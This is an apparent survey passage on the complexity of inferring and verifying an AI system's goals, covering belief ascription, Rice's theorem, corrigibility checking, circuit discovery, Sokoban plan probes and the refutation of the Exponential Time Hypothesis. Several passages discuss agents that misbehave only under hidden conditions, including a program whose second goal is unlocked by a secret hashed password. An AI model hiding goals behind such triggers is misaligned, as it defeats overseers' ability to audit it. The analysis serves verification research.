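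*Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a robot looking for a can that may be at A, B or C. The robot can recognise the can from two metres away, and its utility is 30 minus the number of metres it travels to reach the can. Its beliefs are the set of locations it considers plausible, with no probabilities. Suppose it considers A and B plausible, and plans to travel 11 metres to A and then, if the can isn't there, 4 metres further to B. Its utility is 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. The robot also needs a decision criterion for comparing plans, such as maximin, which chooses the plan with the best worst case.

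An observer sees the robot set off up the left-hand side of the room, towards A and B. If the robot considered only one location plausible, it would go straight there. If it considered all three plausible, a path up the middle would be better. If it considered only B and C plausible, it would keep further right. So the robot must consider A and B plausible but not C. The observer can now predict that the robot will carry on until it can see whether the can is at A or B, and will turn right if it sees the can at B.

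Some behaviour fits no beliefs. If the robot first walked in a circle without seeing anything new, the circle would lengthen its trip wherever the can was, so no set of plausible locations could justify it. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) describe a class of "goal-seeking" agents that can be modelled in this way, and give conditions under which only one model fits.

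To ascribe beliefs over a whole run, they assume a simple rule for how beliefs change. After each observation, the agent keeps every plausible world that the observation allows, and it may adopt new ones only if none are left. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Start with every possible initial world, and keep the largest set that makes the agent's behaviour sensible at the start.
2. Follow the agent forward, narrowing the set in each later state to the worlds that its observations allow.
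3. If its behaviour in some state isn't sensible given that set, remove the worlds responsible and start again. If no worlds are left, no beliefs of this kind fit.
4. If an observation contradicts every remaining world, begin a new round from that point.

This takes time $O(i^2 \cdot m \cdot c)$, where $i$ is the number of possible initial worlds, $m$ is the number of internal states the agent can pass through, and $c$ is the cost of finding suitable beliefs for a single state. The first factor is $i^2$ because each restart removes at least one world, and there are at most $i$ rounds.

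With $i$ possible worlds there are $2^i$ sets of worlds, but the algorithm doesn't have to search through them because of an assumption called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an action that is the best choice for each of two sets of plausible worlds is also the best choice for the two sets combined. Maximin satisfies this principle. There is therefore always a single largest set that fits, and the algorithm never has to put back a world it has removed.

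The running time can still be large. In this model, actions have fixed effects, so all randomness must be part of the initial world. A task with 20 coin flips has about a million initial worlds, which makes $i^2$ about a trillion. The algorithm also treats the search for beliefs in a single state as a separate subroutine, whose running time $c$ could be long because it compares the agent's behaviour with the alternatives.

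The other assumptions are that runs are finite, the agent remembers all its earlier states, and the observer knows the agent's goal and decision criterion. Because of the last assumption, the algorithm doesn't solve the harder problem of inferring beliefs and goals together.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has it. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can verify what an AI system will do.

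*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof. Suppose a program that never answers lacks the property, and some program Q has it. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then behaves like Q. If M stops, the new program has the property. If M never stops, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the program that never answers has the property instead, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

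Playing the tiger task optimally is a non-trivial property, so no algorithm can decide it for every program. This remains true even among programs that respond promptly at every tick. A program can behave like the tiger machine while running M for one step per tick, and start opening the wrong doors if M ever stops. Such a program is optimal if and only if M never stops.

Three limits on the theorem matter here:

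- It doesn't apply to a property that every program has, such as fitting *some* interpretation when the interpretation is unrestricted.
- It doesn't apply to finite machines, which lack the memory to run an arbitrary M. When checking a one-state machine against an endless POMDP is undecidable, the difficulty comes from the environment, not from Rice's theorem.
- It covers only properties shared by all programs that compute the same function. Biehl and Virgo's definition isn't one of these. The Sondik machine and its three-state copy produce the same outputs, but only the first fits the definition.

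The third limit is that Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, not the program's internal states. Two neural networks can compute the same function while only one of them reaches a given internal state. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, nevertheless include "does this neural network ever reach a certain internal state?" among the questions the theorem covers. Such questions may still be undecidable, but that needs a separate proof. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues more generally that Rice's theorem can't always settle whether a trait such as intelligence or morality is decidable in a machine.

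A similar theorem about complexity holds for finite systems. In *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds*, Goubault-Larrecq and Perrot (2025) study systems in which a circuit computes the next state from the current one. They show that every question in a large class about such systems is NP-hard or coNP-hard, unless its answer is the same for all but finitely many systems. For example, deciding whether some state leads back to itself in one step is NP-complete, and deciding whether every state does is coNP-complete.

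Their theorem concerns the moves between states, not outputs or rewards, so it doesn't directly cover goals. But a similar argument works for the tiger task. Suppose a circuit follows the tiger machine's rule unless its first 100 inputs solve a logic puzzle, in which case it starts opening the wrong doors. The circuit is optimal exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so checking whether such circuits are optimal is coNP-hard.

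### Programs that stop and tests with a time limit

Two papers from 2025 argue that verification becomes possible if we limit the program or the test. Melo and colleagues define alignment using a "judge", a function that accepts or rejects each output given the input. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the judge would accept all its outputs. But if the program always stops and its inputs are $L$ bits long, we can decide this by testing all $2^L$ inputs.

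Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually intractable and suggest designing systems for which the number of cases is closer to $2^{80}$ than to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Even $2^{80}$ tests would take about two weeks on a billion computers, each running a billion tests a second.

Without the limit on input length, the question can be undecidable even for a program that always stops. For example, a program could take a number $n$, run another program M for $n$ steps, and give a bad output if M has stopped by then. This program always stops, but deciding whether it ever gives a bad output means solving the halting problem. Melo and colleagues also warn that putting a model that always stops inside a loop, as AI agents do, can produce a system that doesn't always stop.

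They also propose avoiding the verification problem with a filter that replaces every rejected output with an acceptable one. This works if the judge is quick to run. For goals, the judge would have to decide whether each action is optimal, so the filter would have to do the planning itself.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) studies corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, because an agent could run any program and misbehave only if that program stops, so deciding this would solve the halting problem. Nayebi also claims that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps is exactly zero.

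The proof doesn't establish this, because the algorithm simulates many runs of the agent and reports "safe" if it estimates that violations occur in less than a quarter of them. It would usually approve an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs. A better algorithm is unlikely to fix the problem. Suppose an agent chooses 100 random bits and misbehaves only if they solve a logic puzzle. The probability of a violation is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so the claim would imply that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

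Simulation can still put an upper bound on the rate of violations. If 1,000 independent runs contain none, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that a time limit makes any rule about a program's visible behaviour decidable, but any checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. Without a time limit, watching a program will eventually reveal any forbidden action it takes, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every safe program. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open a safe if it finds one. Showing that it never opens the safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture.

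The same is true of a goal whose optimal policy we already know. In the tiger task, we can prove that a program isn't optimal if it opens a door after a single noise, but we can't prove that a program is optimal from any finite record of its behaviour.

A time limit helps less with other goals than with corrigibility. If an agent disables its off switch, an observer can recognise the violation when it happens. But checking whether an agent's actions are optimal is PSPACE-hard for partly observed tasks, even when the number of steps is small.

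## Finding a goal inside a neural network

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) proves that some basic questions about a neural network's parts take an infeasible amount of computation to answer, even approximately and with full access to the network. Someone with full access can see and change every weight, then run the network again. This ought to make a goal easier to find than it is from outside, and many cognitive scientists hope for a shortcut of this kind, according to the paper. The questions it covers are not about goals, so whether the results apply here depends on what someone has to find in a network to identify its goal.

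### Explaining a decision by its inputs

Research on the complexity of interpreting networks first studied their inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses a classifier to reject papers. An author might ask for a *sufficient reason*, a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. One could be that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The table shows how hard three such questions are when every feature is a yes or a no.

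| Question | Decision tree | Network with a single layer | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most $k$ features reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

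A single-layer network only adds up weighted features, so we can test a proposed reason for a decision by setting every other feature to the value that counts most against that decision. With hidden layers, a feature can count for the decision in one situation and against it in another, so this test no longer works. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that combining just two linear models is enough to make such questions hard, although they stay tractable for a small number of decision trees.

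A sufficient reason identifies the inputs that a decision depended on, but not how the network used them. To find that out, researchers look for the neurons responsible.

### Small circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's neurons that connects its inputs to its outputs. It is *sufficient* if it produces the same output as the whole network when we set all the other neurons to zero. A small sufficient circuit is a short explanation of what the network does.

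For example, suppose a drone's network has two inputs, $p$ (1 if a parcel is on board) and $b$ (1 if the battery is low), and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = p, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; p + b - 1).$$

The drone flies to the customer if $h_1 - h_2$ is at least ½, and otherwise stays where it is.

| Parcel on board | Battery low | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Whole network | Circuit without $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
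| No | No | 0 | 0 | Stay | Stay |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | Stay | Stay |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | Fly | Fly |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | Stay | Stay or fly? It flies |

The circuit without $h_2$ is *locally* sufficient for each of the first three inputs, but it isn't *globally* sufficient, because it gives the wrong output for the fourth. Someone who tested the drone only with a full battery would conclude that $h_1$ explains everything and that the drone always tries to deliver.

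We can test every input when there are only four, but 100 yes-or-no inputs have too many combinations to test, and a neuron missing from the circuit might respond only to the solution of a logic puzzle. We infer that even checking a proposed circuit is coNP-complete when it has to work for all inputs. For a single input, checking takes one run of the network and one of the circuit.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard it is to find many kinds of circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of neurons feeds into the next. Language models contain large blocks of this type.

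| What to find or decide | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit with at most $k$ neurons | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| At most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, and in the second level |
| At most $k$ neurons that switch the output to that of another input when we copy in their activity from it | NP-complete | NP-hard, and in the second level |
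| At most $k$ neurons such that every sufficient circuit contains at least one of them | NP-hard, and in the second level | NP-hard, and in the second level |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, and in the second level |
| Neurons that respond to every example of a concept and to no counterexample | Polynomial time | Open |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron that it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |

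For a given input, the first problem is hard because there are so many candidate circuits to choose from. A network of 100 neurons has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ subsets of 20 neurons. The harder version is to decide whether there is a single circuit that works *for every* input, a form typical of problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard, like the club problem, even in shallow networks where the numbers of inputs and outputs, the weights and the circuit itself are all small. Only the width of the layers needs to grow. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out three kinds of algorithm that may use randomness or fail on a few inputs.

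The two easy problems in the table are useful. To find neurons that respond to a concept, we run the network on examples and counterexamples of the concept and note which neurons exceed a threshold on every example and on no counterexample. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of inputs.

Finding a circuit that fails without one particular neuron is even quicker. The full network gives the right output. Assuming the empty one doesn't, if we remove the neurons one by one in any fixed order, at some point removing a single neuron changes the output from right to wrong. We can find such a point by testing the network with the first half of the neurons removed, then repeating the test on whichever half of the list starts with a success and ends with a failure. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit left just before that removal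 may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed results of a popular automatic method, which goes through a network's components and removes those that hardly affect its behaviour. The method is well suited to finding circuits with at least one essential part. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits or ones that work for all inputs. Researchers have found that its circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new data.

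### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small example to show how many things "minimal" can mean. A network has two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ each output 1 if the two inputs differ, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components do, which works out to be the same as $x_2$. All of the following circuits reproduce this perfectly:

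| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ | Removing $v_1$ breaks it |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Removing any one component breaks it, but removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ doesn't |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Removing anything at all breaks it |
| $v_1$ | No smaller circuit works |

The last two circuits have nothing in common. One suggests that the network compares its inputs and then undoes the comparison, while the other suggests that it ignores $x_1$. A sufficient circuit is therefore only one possible explanation, just as a goal that fits a system's behaviour may be one of several.

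Hadad and colleagues use a neural-network verifier to find circuits that work beyond a list of examples. A verifier is a program that can prove a limit on a network's output for every input in a region. They give the same input to the network and to a copy of the circuit, and use the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. They tried this on four small image-recognition networks, where each region consisted of slightly changed versions of a given image. When they accepted circuits based on sampled images alone, only 9.5% to 46.5% stayed within the set amount throughout the region, depending on the network. All the circuits found with the verifier did, and they were only slightly larger. On one standard set of images, the average circuit grew from 16.5 to 19.2 components, but the time to find it rose from a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes.

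They can also sometimes prove that no smaller circuit exists. To do this, they look for groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. If there are five such groups and no two overlap, every working circuit needs at least five components. Some of the circuits they found had exactly the minimum size proved this way. The proof requires that adding components never breaks a working circuit, which is false for the six-component example but true for some of the guarantees the verifier can check.

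These guarantees cover small regions around known inputs, so they lie between local and global sufficiency. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models.

### Is finding a goal one of the hard problems?

None of the theorems above is about goal circuits, so applying them to goals requires showing that locating a goal means solving one of the hard problems. In some cases it does. Suppose one part of a drone's network reads an order form and chooses between two customers, and another part flies the drone to the chosen one. The part that chooses could be any network $M$. The smallest set of neurons that reproduces the choice for a given order is then the smallest sufficient circuit in $M$ for that order. So finding the smallest part of a network that sets its goal can be NP-hard, even for someone who knows the possible goals and which neurons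 handle the flying. This is an inference from Adolfi and colleagues' theorem.

Ruling out other goals is hard for a different reason. Suppose a group of neurons explains the drone's deliveries in every test. To show that delivering is the drone's only goal, an auditor has to show that the other neurons never send it somewhere else. That is as hard as checking that a circuit works for all inputs, even for an auditor who can read every weight.

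On the other hand, people looking for a goal rarely need the *smallest* circuit. A circuit with some unnecessary neurons may show well enough where the goal is, and a single neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour gives them somewhere to start. They can also guess what the goal might be and look for neurons that respond to it, which takes polynomial time. But this only tests the goals they thought of, and a neuron that responds to customers' houses may just be part of the drone's map. To find out, they would have to change the neuron's activity and see whether the drone flies somewhere else.

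Even knowing a network's complete circuit may not be enough to tell whether it has a given goal. The two-state machine that walks away from the tiger for a payment has no hidden parts, yet checking whether machines like it act optimally is PSPACE-hard. If having a goal means acting optimally, reading the weights doesn't make this check easier. Reading the weights helps more if having a goal means having an internal part that represents it. It is then much easier to confirm a suspected goal, but not much easier to rule out goals that nobody suspected.

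### Reading a plan in a Sokoban player

The best-studied example of such an internal representation comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The network learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether it made plans anyway.

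They guessed that the network might represent two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The test had three stages:

1. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of the network's activity. Each probe saw only the 32 numbers that the network stores for one square. After training on 3,000 games, the probes predicted the player's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board.
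2. They drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows formed paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a path turned out to be blocked. When they made the player wait for five steps before moving, the arrows became more accurate.
3. They changed the plan. In 200 specially designed levels the player could take a short or a long route, and normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction to the start of the long one. At the network's last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns. A similar change made it push a box the long way round in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1%.

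The last stage matters most, because a probe can pick up information that a network stores but never uses.

Solving Sokoban puzzles is PSPACE-complete in general, but training a linear probe is a routine calculation because the probe only decodes a plan that the network has already computed. Deciding whether that plan is the best one would still be hard.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found that a similar network's plan can be read without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square. In 59 of them, high values mark the path that a box or the player will take. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They also understood the mechanism well enough to improve it. The network had trained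 only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they made the connections that extend a path 1.4 times as strong.

Two goals that call for the same moves would produce the same arrows, so a plan doesn't identify the goal behind it. The closest thing to a stored goal is a group of eight channels that mostly mark the targets. The network builds paths backwards from those targets. The researchers already knew the goal because they had chosen the reward. They couldn't find a pattern in 21 of the channels, so even in this small network they haven't ruled out other influences on the player.

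### Are trained networks easier than the worst case?

The hardness proofs use networks designed to be difficult. Adolfi and colleagues accepted that training might produce networks whose structure makes circuits easy to find, but thought the evidence "speaks against this". Much of the field also believed in *superposition*, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they have more concepts to represent than neurons. A well-known example was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

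In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread this evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that in one open language model about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how strong a neuron's response must be to count.

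Two more technical studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another language model. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospels, and in both cases it contributes the name "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

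Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied while making its predictions only 2.9% worse. In a test of 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. Within one family of models, the number needed for each word or word-piece rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

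If these findings hold up, they undermine the pessimism about what neurons represent. But readable neurons alone don't make the hard problems easy. In a network made of logic gates, every neuron computes one function that we can state exactly, such as "active if both of these inputs are". Deciding whether such a network ever outputs 1 is still NP-complete, because the gates can encode any logic puzzle. Some regularity in how neurons combine would make circuits easy to find, but the studies of single neurons provide less evidence of that. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. That is encouraging, though the researchers chose the examples.

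The same limit applies to all of this evidence, since it describes how neurons behave on samples of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability partly to predict what models will do in unfamiliar situations. In the drone's network, $h_2$ is readable, but nobody would learn what it does from observing flights with a full battery.

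Readable neurons should help most with the problems that were already easy. If a single neuron represents a goal, one pass through the network on suitable examples can find it, and a description of every neuron would let people search for goals they hadn't thought to test. An earlier version of the model narrows the search further. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had added. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that their written reasoning doesn't reveal.

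## Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

Trained networks may be easier to read than the ones in hardness proofs, and real tasks may be easier to solve. The case for pessimism rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Deciding whether a system has a goal of a given kind is hard in the worst case.
2. The systems people want to understand resemble the worst case.
3. The observer needs an exact answer.

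If all three premises are true, nobody can determine in practice whether a system is goal-directed. Worst-case hardness still has good support, although one of the assumptions behind it collapsed in October 2026. The other two premises have much weaker support.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The logic puzzles in hardness proofs are often versions of 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is yes, $x_4$ is no, or $x_7$ is yes", each with three yes-or-no variables. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. 3-SAT is NP-complete, but that doesn't tell us how slow the best algorithm has to be. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for the worst puzzles with $n$ variables.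 This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which could still be true if the best algorithm took only $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps.

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm solves a puzzle with $n$ variables and $m$ conditions in

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field. Each $O$ hides a constant. Since $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, whose core an internal Claude model found with no human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages, which Cook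 (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes.

The new running time makes no difference at realistic sizes. If we set the hidden constant in the exponent to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, a puzzle with a million variables has an exponent of about 967,000 instead of a million. The exponent falls to half of $n$ only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the actual algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits and more than any computer could store.

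The SAT solvers used in practice guess values for some variables, and when they reach a contradiction, they add a condition that stops them from repeating the mistake. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat this method.

### What the refutation changes

Many proofs used ETH to show that a problem needs at least a certain amount of time. These proofs no longer support their time bounds, though the bounds may still be true. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm running in time $f(k)\cdot n^{\sqrt k}$ can find $k$ people who all know each other in a club of $n$. If $f(k)$ were small, such an algorithm would find ten such people in a club of 10,000 in about 4.5 trillion steps, or 75 minutes at a billion steps a second. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but ETH no longer rules it out.

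ETH also gave a reason to treat W[1]-hardness as a sign of intractability, because it implied that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. That argument no longer holds, but a fast algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would still solve the club problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Researchers still prove W[1]-hardness results, as Siam (2026) does in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*. Siam also defends a time bound without assuming ETH, by showing that a much faster method would yield a 3-SAT algorithm that beats even the new ones.

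NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness keep their meaning because their definitions rely on reductions and P versus NP remains open. The refutation can't affect undecidability, which doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

A faster 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A route through 30 towns needs about 900 variables if each pairing of a town with a position in the route gets its own. An ordinary method solves the original problem in about a trillion steps, so a 3-SAT algorithm that takes slightly fewer than $2^{900}$ steps is useless here. Checking whether a machine acts optimally in a partly observed task is harder still. That problem is PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial-time translation into 3-SAT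 would prove that NP equals PSPACE.

Most experts had believed ETH, so it seems reasonable to be slightly less sure of P ≠ NP now that ETH has been refuted, but the refutation provides no method for solving NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Bill Gasarch notes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if 3-SAT were in P, every other problem in NP would be too, which he considers a reason to believe that it isn't. No comparable theorem supported ETH. He suggests replacing ETH with the weaker hypothesis that, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^c}$ steps. Even with $c = 1/2$, some large puzzles would be infeasible, since $2^{\sqrt n}$ is about $10^{30}$ for 10,000 variables.

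### Hard, random and structured inputs

A problem is hard in the worst case if every algorithm is slow on some inputs, and hard on average if every algorithm is slow on typical inputs from some random source. The club problem shows that a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs. Suppose each pair of people in a club of 10,000 has a 50% chance of knowing each other. To find ten people who all know each other, we can pick anyone, keep only the 5,000 or so people they know, pick one of those, keep the 2,500 or so who know both, and so on. About 20 people are left when we pick the tenth.

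Random inputs aren't always easy, though. The largest such group in this club probably has about 21 members, while the simple method usually stops at around 13. For very large clubs, nobody knows a polynomial-time method that reliably finds groups much more than half as big as the largest. Modern cryptography also relies on problems that are hard on average, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would guarantee that such problems exist.

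Real inputs are rarely random, and some have a structure that makes them easy to solve. For example, a logic puzzle may have a *strong backdoor*, which is a set of variables such that the rest of the puzzle is easy whatever values those variables have. A puzzle with 1,000 variables and a known backdoor of ten can be solved as 1,024 easy puzzles. Siam's paper gives an algorithm that finds one type of strong backdoor in time proportional to the length of the puzzle, as long as the backdoor is very small.

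Whether AI systems resemble the worst case therefore depends on how people make them. Training doesn't select for systems that are hard to interpret, and the evidence on the structure of trained networks is mixed. But someone who wants to hide a goal can build a hard case. Suppose a program pursues a second goal only after it receives a secret password, and stores only a scrambled version of that password. If the scrambling method is good enough, nobody knows a feasible way to recover a long random password, even from the full program. An observer might notice that the program checks for a password but couldn't produce the one that triggers the second goal.

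### Tasks with informative observations

For checking, what matters is whether the supposed environment is a hard one. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, noticed that the tasks in a classic hardness proof give the agent no information about the hidden state. They asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition is that for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

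$$\sum_o \big|\Pr(o \mid b) - \Pr(o \mid b')\big| \;\ge\; \lambda \sum_s \big|b(s) - b'(s)\big|,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. In words, beliefs that differ a lot must lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation. If the tiger agent heard a noise after every action, and the noise was right 85% of the time, $\lambda$ would be 0.7. With noises that are right only half the time, it would be zero.

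Under this condition, old information soon stops mattering. Two observers who start with different beliefs and then see the same actions and observations will, on average, come to agree. An agent can therefore act almost optimally by using only its recent history. For a task with $S$ hidden states, $A$ actions, $O$ observations and $H$ steps, the algorithm finds a policy whose expected total is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in time

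$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\lambda^4},$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is *quasi-polynomial*, which means that it grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$. At $n = 60$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about 32 billion, or half a minute of work at a billion steps a second, whereas $2^n$ steps would take 36 years. At $n = 1{,}000$ it is already about $10^{30}$.

The algorithm works whether or not ETH is true. But Golowich and colleagues used ETH to prove that no algorithm can be much faster, so if ETH is false, a polynomial-time algorithm might exist. The constants are also a problem in practice. The proof guarantees only that the gap between the two observers' beliefs, on a suitable measure, shrinks to at most $1 - \lambda^4/2^{40}$ times its previous size at each step. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the guaranteed reduction is small until trillions of steps have passed, although real beliefs may converge far sooner.

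Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, found a weaker condition that is also enough. A task is $\rho$-decodable if the hidden state, whatever it is, can be guessed correctly from the latest observation with probability at least $\rho$. If $\rho$ is one half, at least one of seven consecutive guesses is correct more than 99% of the time. If the planner could identify a correct guess, it could discard all earlier history. It can't, so it stores a probability for each possibility, which takes much less memory than the full history.

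An observer can easily check this condition, because linear programming gives the largest possible $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas calculating the largest possible $\lambda$ is NP-hard. A proposed interpretation includes its environment, so the observer can calculate $\rho$ first to see whether the task is one of the easier ones. If it is, and the machine and the task are given as tables, the observer can estimate the best possible total and compare it with the machine's total to see whether the machine is close to optimal. This use of the algorithm is an inference. Large tasks with very uninformative observations remain hard, since blind guessing among $S$ hidden states guarantees a $\rho$ of only $1/S$.

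### How exact does the answer have to be?

Both algorithms find nearly optimal policies, which is often enough, as with the chess program that loses one game in a thousand.

If we allow a small error, discounting also lets us ignore the distant future, as in the tiger task, where 149 steps were enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards after step $t$ carry a fraction $0.9^t$ of the total weight. To make this less than 1%, we need

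$$t > \frac{\ln 100}{\ln (1/0.9)} \approx 43.7,$$

so 44 steps are enough. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10, and ignoring everything after step 44 changes the total by less than 0.1.

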